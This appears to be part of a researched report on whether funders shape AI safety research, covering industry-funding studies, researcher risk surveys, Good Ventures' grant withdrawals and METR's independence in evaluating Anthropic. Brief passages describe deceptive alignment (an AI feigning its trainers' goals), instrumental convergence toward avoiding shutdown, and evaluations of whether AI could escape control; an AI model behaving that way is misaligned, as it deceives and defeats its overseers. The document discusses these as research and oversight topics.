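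Sponsors also influence which questions researchers ask. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) summarises 36 articles on this, collected by Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the university. Nineteen showed that companies favour research on things they can sell. Food companies, for instance, typically fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than studies of whole diets. The best evidence of intent comes from seven articles that used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These articles describe companies planning research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits.

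The other ten articles reported what researchers said about their experience. Those who accepted industry money tended to be more comfortable with industry's role in setting the agenda, which could mean that the money changed their attitudes or that sceptics had refused it.

### Company money in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the cigarette maker Philip Morris covertly looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. The study covered 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding the authors could establish, 77 (52%) had received money from a large technology company at some point. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the share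 was 19 of 33 (58%).

The paper's counts for everyone working on AI, 48 of 83, also come to 58%, so companies funded ethics researchers about as often as other AI researchers. The higher figure for ethics researchers therefore does not show that companies were courting their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone, and they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. They did point out that Google accepts the general argument when it suits the company. Google had questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog critical of Google, because Google's rival Oracle was paying for that work.

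Newer studies cover many more papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Of the company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with none. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers instead, and found that more than a third of the 2024 papers on language processing had an author who worked for a company. The field's main conferences do not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

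*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias. Donors who worry about existential risk also fund alignment and testing, so a nonprofit's choice of these topics does not show whose priorities the nonprofit is following.

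These studies count ties, topics or citations, and none shows whether company money changes what AI researchers conclude. Applying Oostrom's method to AI would require many cases in which groups with different funders tested the same model for the same danger, including unpublished tests.

Social media research is a closely related field with better data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, and most of these articles did not disclose it. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The definition of a tie is broad, since one recent paper written with a company's employee is enough. But the count relies on public records, which miss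 much company funding. When the team checked these records against journal editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

Authors with company ties were overrepresented in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to blame users, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot prove that funding caused it. Company support was also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of it. A few long relationships could therefore account for much of any influence, as in the simulations of industrial selection.

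*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a finding can depend on a choice few readers notice, which is how strong the evidence has to be. Meta's researchers accepted evidence that Facebook improved well-being if a result that strong had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. Academics and Meta staff who studied the 2020 US election together used a stricter standard and corrected for having tested many outcomes. They found that people who left the platform were slightly less likely to vote for Trump. The probability of a result that strong arising by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so they did not count it as an effect, although it would have met the standard used for well-being. The stricter standard is better practice, but it has to apply to benefits and harms alike. A group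 whose funder expects AI to be dangerous could make the opposite mistake by accepting weak evidence of danger and demanding strong evidence of safety.

### Donors with a cause and nothing to sell

Very few studies measure how donors who want to advance a cause, and have no product to sell, affect the conclusions of the work they fund. The best data on nonprofits concern corporate donors. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched grants from companies' charitable foundations with the comments that nonprofits sent to US regulators between 2003 and 2016. A grant of at least $5,000 made a nonprofit 76% more likely to comment within a year on a rule that the donor company had also commented on, according to Chicago Booth. The economists accounted for companies' tendency to fund groups with similar interests. They also found that recent recipients' comments were closer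 in content to the company's than those of other nonprofits. This is good evidence that charitable gifts can affect what advocacy groups say, but these donors had profits at stake.

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy. They concluded that the most generous funders have significant influence, mainly over which questions analysts ask, and that analysts censor themselves. Their study is the closest match to AI safety, because it also concerns policy experts who depend on grants and write about a catastrophe that has not happened. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) emphasises the nuclear industry's role in this influence. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that takes positions in these debates.

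In the drug trials in the table's first row, 72% of those funded by nonprofits and other non-federal institutions had positive outcomes, a rate between those for government and industry. A charity that exists to cure a disease may hope for good news almost as much as a company does. But the comparison is rough, because the funders may also have backed different kinds of trial. The company trials tended to be at a later stage, when a drug is more likely to succeed, and Scientific American gives no comparison that adjusts for such differences.

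In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined whether researchers' convictions bias their findings when no sponsor is involved. They used an experiment in which 71 teams received the same data and estimated whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Five choices about how to set up the analysis explained about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

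Auspurg and Brüderl soon found a coding error in that analysis, reported in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026). The error had in effect dropped 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Researchers' convictions might still influence their findings, but this experiment is not good evidence that they do.

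Borjas and Breznau describe an older experiment that is more relevant to donors. Psychologists reviewed one of two versions of a paper about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions were identical except that the activists had better well-being than other students in the first and worse in the second. Left-leaning reviewers rated the first version significantly higher. Like reviewers, grantmakers judge the quality of other people's work, so they could sincerely mistake work they agree with for good work.

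Whether a donor with a cause is a safer sponsor than a company probably depends on the research question. Such a donor gains no sales from favorable results, so it has less reason to hide unfavorable ones. A foundation that pays to test a safety technique, like the statin maker before human trials, wants to learn of a failure before spending more. The same foundation may be much less receptive to evidence that the danger is small, because that would undermine its reason for giving. A company that misjudges its product eventually loses customers or lawsuits, but a donor can be wrong for decades without facing either. If a donor has a stake in an AI company, the drug studies are a closer guide to how its funding might affect work on that company's models.

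The effect of funding also depends on the kind of document. If donors with a cause biased experiments as much as drug companies bias trials, about a fifth of the results they welcome would be due to that bias, too few to create a consensus where none existed. The passive smoking reviews show a much larger gap, and a policy report on AI risk is more like those reviews than like a trial, because its author decides which evidence to include and how much weight to give it.

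## Research organisations: do their conclusions follow the funder?

Researchers can compare sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drug, but they can't observe the same AI safety organisation both with and without Coefficient Giving's money. They can make rougher comparisons by surveying researchers who never needed the money, examining disputes among recipients to see how closely they follow the funder, and checking whether recipients that lose their grants start to speak differently.

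### What researchers without the money think

If donors had created the belief that AI could be catastrophic, researchers who don't need their grants should mostly reject it. The longest record of what such researchers think is a series of surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth replied, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that their answers varied greatly. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

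The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. It included four questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. On every question, a majority put the chance at 5% or more. The share who put it at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Respondents to the 2024 survey that Alexander cites were slightly more concerned.

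Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme began in the same year as Grace's first survey and had grown large by 2023. The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% over that period. Different people responded each time, so the comparison is imperfect, but the steady median is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors made machine learning researchers in general more afraid of AI.

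The surveys are not fully independent of the donors. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, so the people who wrote the questions had a funding tie that most respondents lacked. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. If 45% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and this view was half as common among the 85% who didn't reply, then about 26% of everyone invited held it. If no non-respondents held it, the share would be about 7%. That last assumption is extreme, so a substantial minority of the field probably held the view, but the survey can't establish that the true share was close to half.

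The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One version asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another version asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, and the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the two groups' answers can't both be taken literally. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their estimates didn't reach 50% for every occupation becoming automatable until 2116. These answers are better read as a rough level of concern than as calculated probabilities.

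Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The organisers attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

The surveys support the claim that many researchers outside the donors' influence take the risk seriously, but not the much higher estimates common among prominent recipients. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a possible reason for the gap. In its survey of 111 AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

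The arguments may persuade people who learn them, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to seek them out, and some people learn them in courses that the donors pay for. Surveying people before and after such a course, along with similar applicants who didn't get a place, would help separate these explanations.

### Where recipients disagree

Recipients who repeated their funder's opinions would hold similar opinions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The table shows some of these estimates and each person's connection to the funding.

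| Person | Connection to AI safety funding | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relies on donors | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Directs the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy recipient | Over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center, a past recipient | 46% |
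| Vitalik Buterin | Donor to the Future of Life Institute | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Retired academic who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Long-time head of AI research at Meta | Under 0.01% |

Some of these people were estimating the chance of extinction, others the chance of a permanent loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, whose estimate is 20%, is hard to place in such a table. He was a university professor when he began warning about extinction in 2023, and two years later he started a nonprofit, LawZero, with money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, among others.

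The recipients in the table all think the danger is large, so their disagreement over whether the risk is 46% or 95% doesn't show whether donors prefer people who think it is high. Recipients who think the risk is low, or far off, are better evidence on that question.

Open Philanthropy funded interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory where Nora Belrose led the work. In 2023 Belrose argued that a pause in AI development would probably backfire, and later that year she and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easy to control. Yudkowsky's institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded in the past, wants an international halt to AI development.

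EleutherAI also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or modify the models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, another recipient, led a 2023 report warning that some future models could be too dangerous to release this way.

Recipients also disagree about whether people should work at AI companies. In 2024 Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, urged the careers charity 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The charity, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy funding, kept listing some safety and security jobs there.

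Researchers disagree most about how soon very capable AI will arrive. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human researchers within about two years. The same month, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued on a podcast that AI able to replace human workers was still decades away. They and a third Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, then left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all the work in the economy. Some people in AI safety saw this as a betrayal.

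Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient, so if dependence on a funder reliably changed people's views, Epoch's staff should have been among the most affected. Coefficient renewed its support in 2026, so Epoch doesn't seem to have lost its funding for employing people with these views. But the departures made the field less varied, and a survey of AI safety organisations after that April would have missed all three founders.

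lukeprog, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, tried to show that people it paid felt free to criticise AI companies, and posted examples from its staff and recipients. He called it a convenience sample. A reader noticed that some of the examples came from journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and lukeprog confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. The remaining examples show that such criticism was possible, but not how common it was, or whether criticising the funder was as safe as criticising a company.

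### A prize for changing the funder's mind

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy (2023) described it as the successor to a competition by the FTX Future Fund, which had collapsed before it could award its much larger prizes. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000.

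Most of the winning entries argued for less alarm. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to three economists. Investors would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make everyone rich soon, and none if they expected it to kill everyone. Either belief should raise interest rates, and the economists argued that rates showed no sign of it.

The other first prize went to Pope, who attacked an analogy with human evolution. Some researchers fear that an AI's abilities could suddenly outpace its good behaviour, as human abilities outpaced what evolution had selected for. Pope replied that the human leap came from culture, which let people pass on what they had learned instead of starting again each generation. AI training already retains what a model learns, so he saw no reason to expect the same sudden change.

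David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pretends to share its trainers' goals so that it can pursue its own later, was less than 1% likely by default. Wheaton thought a model would probably learn to want what its trainers wanted before it could form such a plan. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for using historical comparisons to estimate the risk from AI. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates, who argued that a few very dangerous scenarios can make the average risk look much higher than the risk in a typical future.

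Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, debated for months. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded the tournament, but afterwards it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research.

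Few funders pay people to argue that their largest concerns are exaggerated, so the contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to hear such arguments, but weaker evidence that they affected its grants. The judges did not endorse every winning argument, and Schukraft did not report that any entry had changed the funder's estimates. The prizes totalled $300,000, less than 0.1% of what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by then. A sceptic could win $50,000 once, but would need regular grants to make a career of such work. The grants to Epoch and the forecasting institute therefore matter more than the prizes, because they paid for years of research whose results might not suit the funder.

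### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that received less than 5% of its annual grants. It said that expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted to focus on work they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the recipients' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made it. This was a rare case of the donors openly overruling the staff.

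The announcement did not list the areas, but people who knew the recipients identified several, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and whether AI systems could have moral status. Good Ventures also stopped paying to build the rationalist community around LessWrong. Alexander Berger said Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on the moral status of AI, and that the change was a reminder of the danger of relying on one funder.

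Moskovitz explained his reasons more fully in the public discussion that followed. He objected when people reduced them to public relations, although he agreed that reputation was part of it. He also felt responsible for whatever he funded, had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default, and did not have the time or energy to defend every grant. He would rather miss some good opportunities than go on that way.

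The clearest effects were on Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy had given it two sets of grants, of $4.5 million and $2.96 million, according to the funder's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* and *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)*. The second set included a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects, so Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from part of Lightcone's work before the donors' 2024 decision.

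Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone, even for work on AI risk, because it also did community-building. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still considered LessWrong, Lightcone's forum, well worth funding. One of them, Eli Rose, later said publicly that the forum had been strongly positive for AI safety.

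Lightcone was already short of money, partly because it had returned about half of what it received from the FTX Future Fund. Its annual budget had fallen from about $8 million to $3 million, and by late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank. It asked the public for $3 million and had raised just over $2.1 million by the following January, which was enough to keep it operating.

Lightcone did not become less worried about AI after losing Good Ventures' money. In 2025 it built the website for *AI 2027* and helped promote a book in which Yudkowsky and a colleague argued that building superintelligence would kill everyone. If Lightcone's staff had held these views only to please the foundation, the views would probably have softened by then. But the staff may have had another incentive to keep them, because Lightcone now relied more on its own readers, many of whom share its fears.

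One case can't show how other organisations would react. Lightcone had a venue to rent out, a loyal readership and some money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. A research group with none of these might have closed, leaving no later work to compare with its earlier work.

### What people feared to say

Habryka's strongest accusation was that Open Philanthropy rewarded people who knew what not to say. On *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast that its makers called one-sided, he said the change came between mid-2023 and early 2024, when he thought Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation. By his account, staff then had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions, so a project had to look obviously safe. Habryka wrote elsewhere that nobody would tell recipients these rules, and that those who failed to infer them would get less money.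 He also claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided any policy group even slightly right of centre.

lukeprog rejected that last claim, and said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre work to other funders. But when a reader asked why his post didn't mention Good Ventures, he confirmed that the foundation had told his team it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and were far from what Habryka had described. Habryka replied that most readers of the original post would have believed there was no such reluctance.

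They also disagreed about how much other donors could make up for it. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog said this was wrong, including for his own AI policy team. Habryka accepted that the share might be much lower for that team.

A funder's vagueness about what it won't support matters more than exactly where it draws the line. Recipients who know that a funder won't pay for one kind of project can look for that money elsewhere, but if they have to guess, they may avoid anything similar, including work the funder would have supported. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that his own decisions had a chilling effect, and wrote that he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. But he had also chosen to explain fewer of those decisions, because each explanation gave people more to attack.

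For more than a year, researchers interested in AI's moral status could not get funding from Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, for reasons unrelated to any finding on the subject. This is a documented case of a donor's preferences affecting which questions researchers could study. In October 2025 Good Ventures reopened funding for this research and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy work.

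Habryka described pressure to avoid strange ideas, controversial associates and right-wing politics, which in some cases could make a group sound less alarmed. None of this suggests that the donors pushed people to exaggerate the danger. lukeprog wrote that Yudkowsky attributes effective altruists' cautious language about extinction largely to what people can say "in polite company", but said his own caution came from doubt about how confidently anyone can predict the effects of future technology. He had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, although he became more agnostic once he gave weight to other people's opinions. He encouraged those who are more certain to argue their case loudly.

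Complaints that researchers fear their funders predate the Good Ventures decision. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk, published a critique of their own field and wrote that colleagues had warned them that publishing it could lose them funding. They didn't know whether the warnings were justified, but thought that a field with such fears was "neither free nor fair". One reader replied that funders were unlikely to blacklist all of Cremer's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, over one critical author, because it had many researchers and a long record of funding. Junior researchers could still worry about their own careers, though, even if their institute kept its grant.

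*Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a January 2023 forum post, argues that most such fears among honest critics are misplaced, and that a funder would have good reason to reject someone only if their criticism revealed seriously bad thinking. But the funder decides whether the thinking is bad, and people tend to see flaws in arguments against themselves, so a critic with a sound argument could still be rejected.

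*Criticism thread*, another forum post, notes that people there rarely made specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy and invites them to do so. They may have been afraid to criticise it, or they may have had few complaints. An anonymous survey might not settle which, because a detailed complaint about a grant often reveals who wrote it. A funder would learn more by having an outsider interview former recipients and rejected applicants and publish the results without identifying details.

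### The academic case for capture

Academic critics study the culture that the money helped to build. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues trace how ideas about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. In a talk on this research hosted by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ahmed argued that this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". If she is right, people in the field may find it hard to question a forecast without seeming to question the moral purpose that brought them there.

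The criticism is plausible, but *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by design leaves out detailed study of parallel communities, so it can't show that AI safety is unusual. Many climate scientists and public health researchers also chose their subjects for moral reasons, as did many of the AI ethics researchers who criticise AI safety. A stronger test would be whether each community abandons a favourite claim when the evidence contradicts it.

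*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that grants and research attention rarely coincide, which makes simple capture by funders less likely. Interpretability attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while money for governance research came before the publications. The interpretability figure may be misleading because AI companies pay for a lot of this research from their own budgets, which a count of grants would miss. The order of events in governance research is what one would expect if funders had helped to create the field, though any grant takes time to produce a paper.

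It also finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, which would make it easier for researchers to find money outside the main donors. Government may no longer be the larger source, given how quickly Coefficient's AI grants have grown since.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's harms, and Émile Torres make a broader accusation in a 2024 paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle" (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). These movements variously hope to enhance human beings, extend life, settle space or secure a vast future population. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same outlook drives both the race to build artificial general intelligence and much of the effort to make it safe. In their view, funding AI safety research doesn't restrain AI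 companies, because the donors and the people building AI want a similar future. Gebru and Torres recommend building AI systems that have narrow, well-defined purposes and that engineers can test.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, objected that an earlier form of this argument treats movements with different politics as one conspiracy and ignores their egalitarian members. The movements do share people and money, but that doesn't show that everyone in them believes the same things. For example, some effective altruists want to halt AI development, although the bundle's ideas are supposed to make them favour it.

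The argument from eugenic ancestry is open to the objection Klement described. Ancestry could explain why a group overlooks certain people or harms, but finding out whether AI safety researchers do so requires examining their work. Gebru's own institute depends on foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, that favour research on present harms, so the same questions about selection and dependence apply to its conclusions.

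## Evaluators whose funders own shares in AI companies

Companies and governments may rely on a safety evaluation to decide whether to use an AI model, so a biased evaluation can do harm sooner than a biased research paper. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee. He named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as a candidate. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Two critics soon objected that METR was too financially connected to Anthropic to judge its models.

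### The charge against METR

Kevin Bass, the critic who valued Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion, concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that those shares fund the whole network of groups around METR, that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, and that METR would have more money to oversee AI if Anthropic thrived.

The strongest version of the charge is that METR's staff have friends, former colleagues and possible future employers who depend on the same fortune. That could give the staff a reason to go easy on Anthropic even if METR itself never received any of the money.

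SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a more detailed case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which those companies sell the use of their models. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. METR has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Gyges also traced $10 million from Coefficient Giving to METR through RAND.

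These complaints concern three different things: who pays METR, who gives it access, and who decides what it may publish.

### Who pays METR

METR's money comes from donations, plus a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, so Bass's remark about the payroll is false if taken literally. METR's *Why donate?* page also rules out gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies. METR previously allowed gifts from individual employees within limits.

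The rest of Bass's charge depends on money from Coefficient. METR had an early link to that funder because it began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient funded under its former name, Open Philanthropy. METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, and Gyges accepts that it has mostly ended the link.

The more recent link is supposed to be Canary, a joint project in which METR and RAND develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, of which METR expected to receive about $17 million. The Audacious Project is a funding collective whose members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. If the remaining $21 million or so went to RAND, RAND had the larger share.

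Eleven months later, Coefficient gave RAND $10 million over three years. A copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes it as a gift to RAND "in support of its work on Canary". The record doesn't mention METR, and it doesn't show whether the gift was part of the $38 million or separate from it.

The grant record doesn't show that METR received any of this $10 million. Gyges states that METR's recent funding includes it, and admits only to being unable to prove that Coefficient intended the money to end up there. RAND had its own half of Canary to pay for, mainly tests of whether people could misuse AI systems, and the gift would have covered less than half of RAND's apparent share. RAND may still have passed some of the money on to METR. If it did so as a grant, RAND's Form 990 should list METR and the amount.

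Neither Coefficient nor RAND appears on METR's donor list, but the list ends with "many others", so their absence is weak evidence that they are not donors. METR also has a confidentiality policy with six levels of secrecy, which covers funding among other subjects (METR, 2026).

The funders METR does name would have supported Bass's argument better. They include Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both Tallinn and Eric Schmidt were early investors in Anthropic. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought some of the Anthropic shares sold in the FTX bankruptcy. METR bans gifts from employees of AI companies but not from investors in those companies.

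Some of METR's money comes from people or firms that have owned part of Anthropic. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on them. Others on the list, such as the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, have no obvious reason to protect Anthropic.

#### How strong would the incentive be?

If all of the RAND gift did reach METR, it would come to about $3.3 million a year. If METR then published a damning report, Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, and the donors cut every grant by a tenth as a result, METR would lose about $330,000 a year. If the donors were angry enough to stop funding METR, it would lose the full $3.3 million.

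An offended donor is therefore a much greater risk to METR than a falling share price. The shares matter mainly because they might give a donor a reason to take offence. The shareholders we know most about do not seem eager to protect the price. Tallinn wants AI training to stop, and Moskovitz reportedly worries that Anthropic is moving too fast.

Bass's theory is also hard to test. He says that METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic, but also that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by advertising its models and inviting regulation that suits it. The first argument implies that METR's reports will be too kind, and the second that they will be too harsh, so no report could count against the theory.

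### Who gives METR access

Gyges is right that free tokens are worth money. An evaluator may use a great many of them, and if a company stopped providing them, METR would have to buy them or do less testing. But another donor could pay for tokens for models on public sale. Nobody can buy access to a company's unreleased models or internal records. A company's power to refuse that access gives it more leverage over METR than the tokens do, and it would have this power even if METR paid full price for its tokens.

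In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much more access to internal information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to examine that material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

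The same announcement sets a standard of independence under which evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part more clearly than the operational part, since it can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges's best argument is against this comparison. A bank can't send its supervisors home, and they can call on the law if the bank misleads them. METR's team has neither advantage. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it could replace METR with a friendlier organisation and still say it had kept its word.

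Gyges complains that only a tiny fraction of METR's employees work directly on evaluations, but this is a guess, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Even so, six people inside a company of thousands will miss a great deal. If they report a problem, that is good evidence that it exists, but if they report nothing, they may only have been looking elsewhere.

### Who decides what METR publishes

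Two METR publications, released sixteen days apart, show how these terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions. The review appeared on October 20, but METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

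Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under that arrangement. Anthropic can still redact nonpublic information. On November 5, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

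Anthropic removed nothing when it had a veto and removed much more after giving it up, probably because METR had seen much more private material. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, whereas the November assessment drew on a large amount of other private data. Greater access gives an evaluator more evidence for its conclusions, but it can also leave readers with less that they can check.

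Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company that thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, and also for one that wants to stay ahead of its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material either reason would justify. A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's redactions to one of the company's risk reports and found them justified on balance.

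These redactions make METR's funding more important. If METR published all its evidence, readers could check the reasoning and ignore the donors. When most of the best evidence is secret, readers have to trust METR's judgment, so anything that might bias it becomes relevant.

Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR after working at Open Philanthropy, had warned about this six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". She thought talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

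### What METR has said about Anthropic

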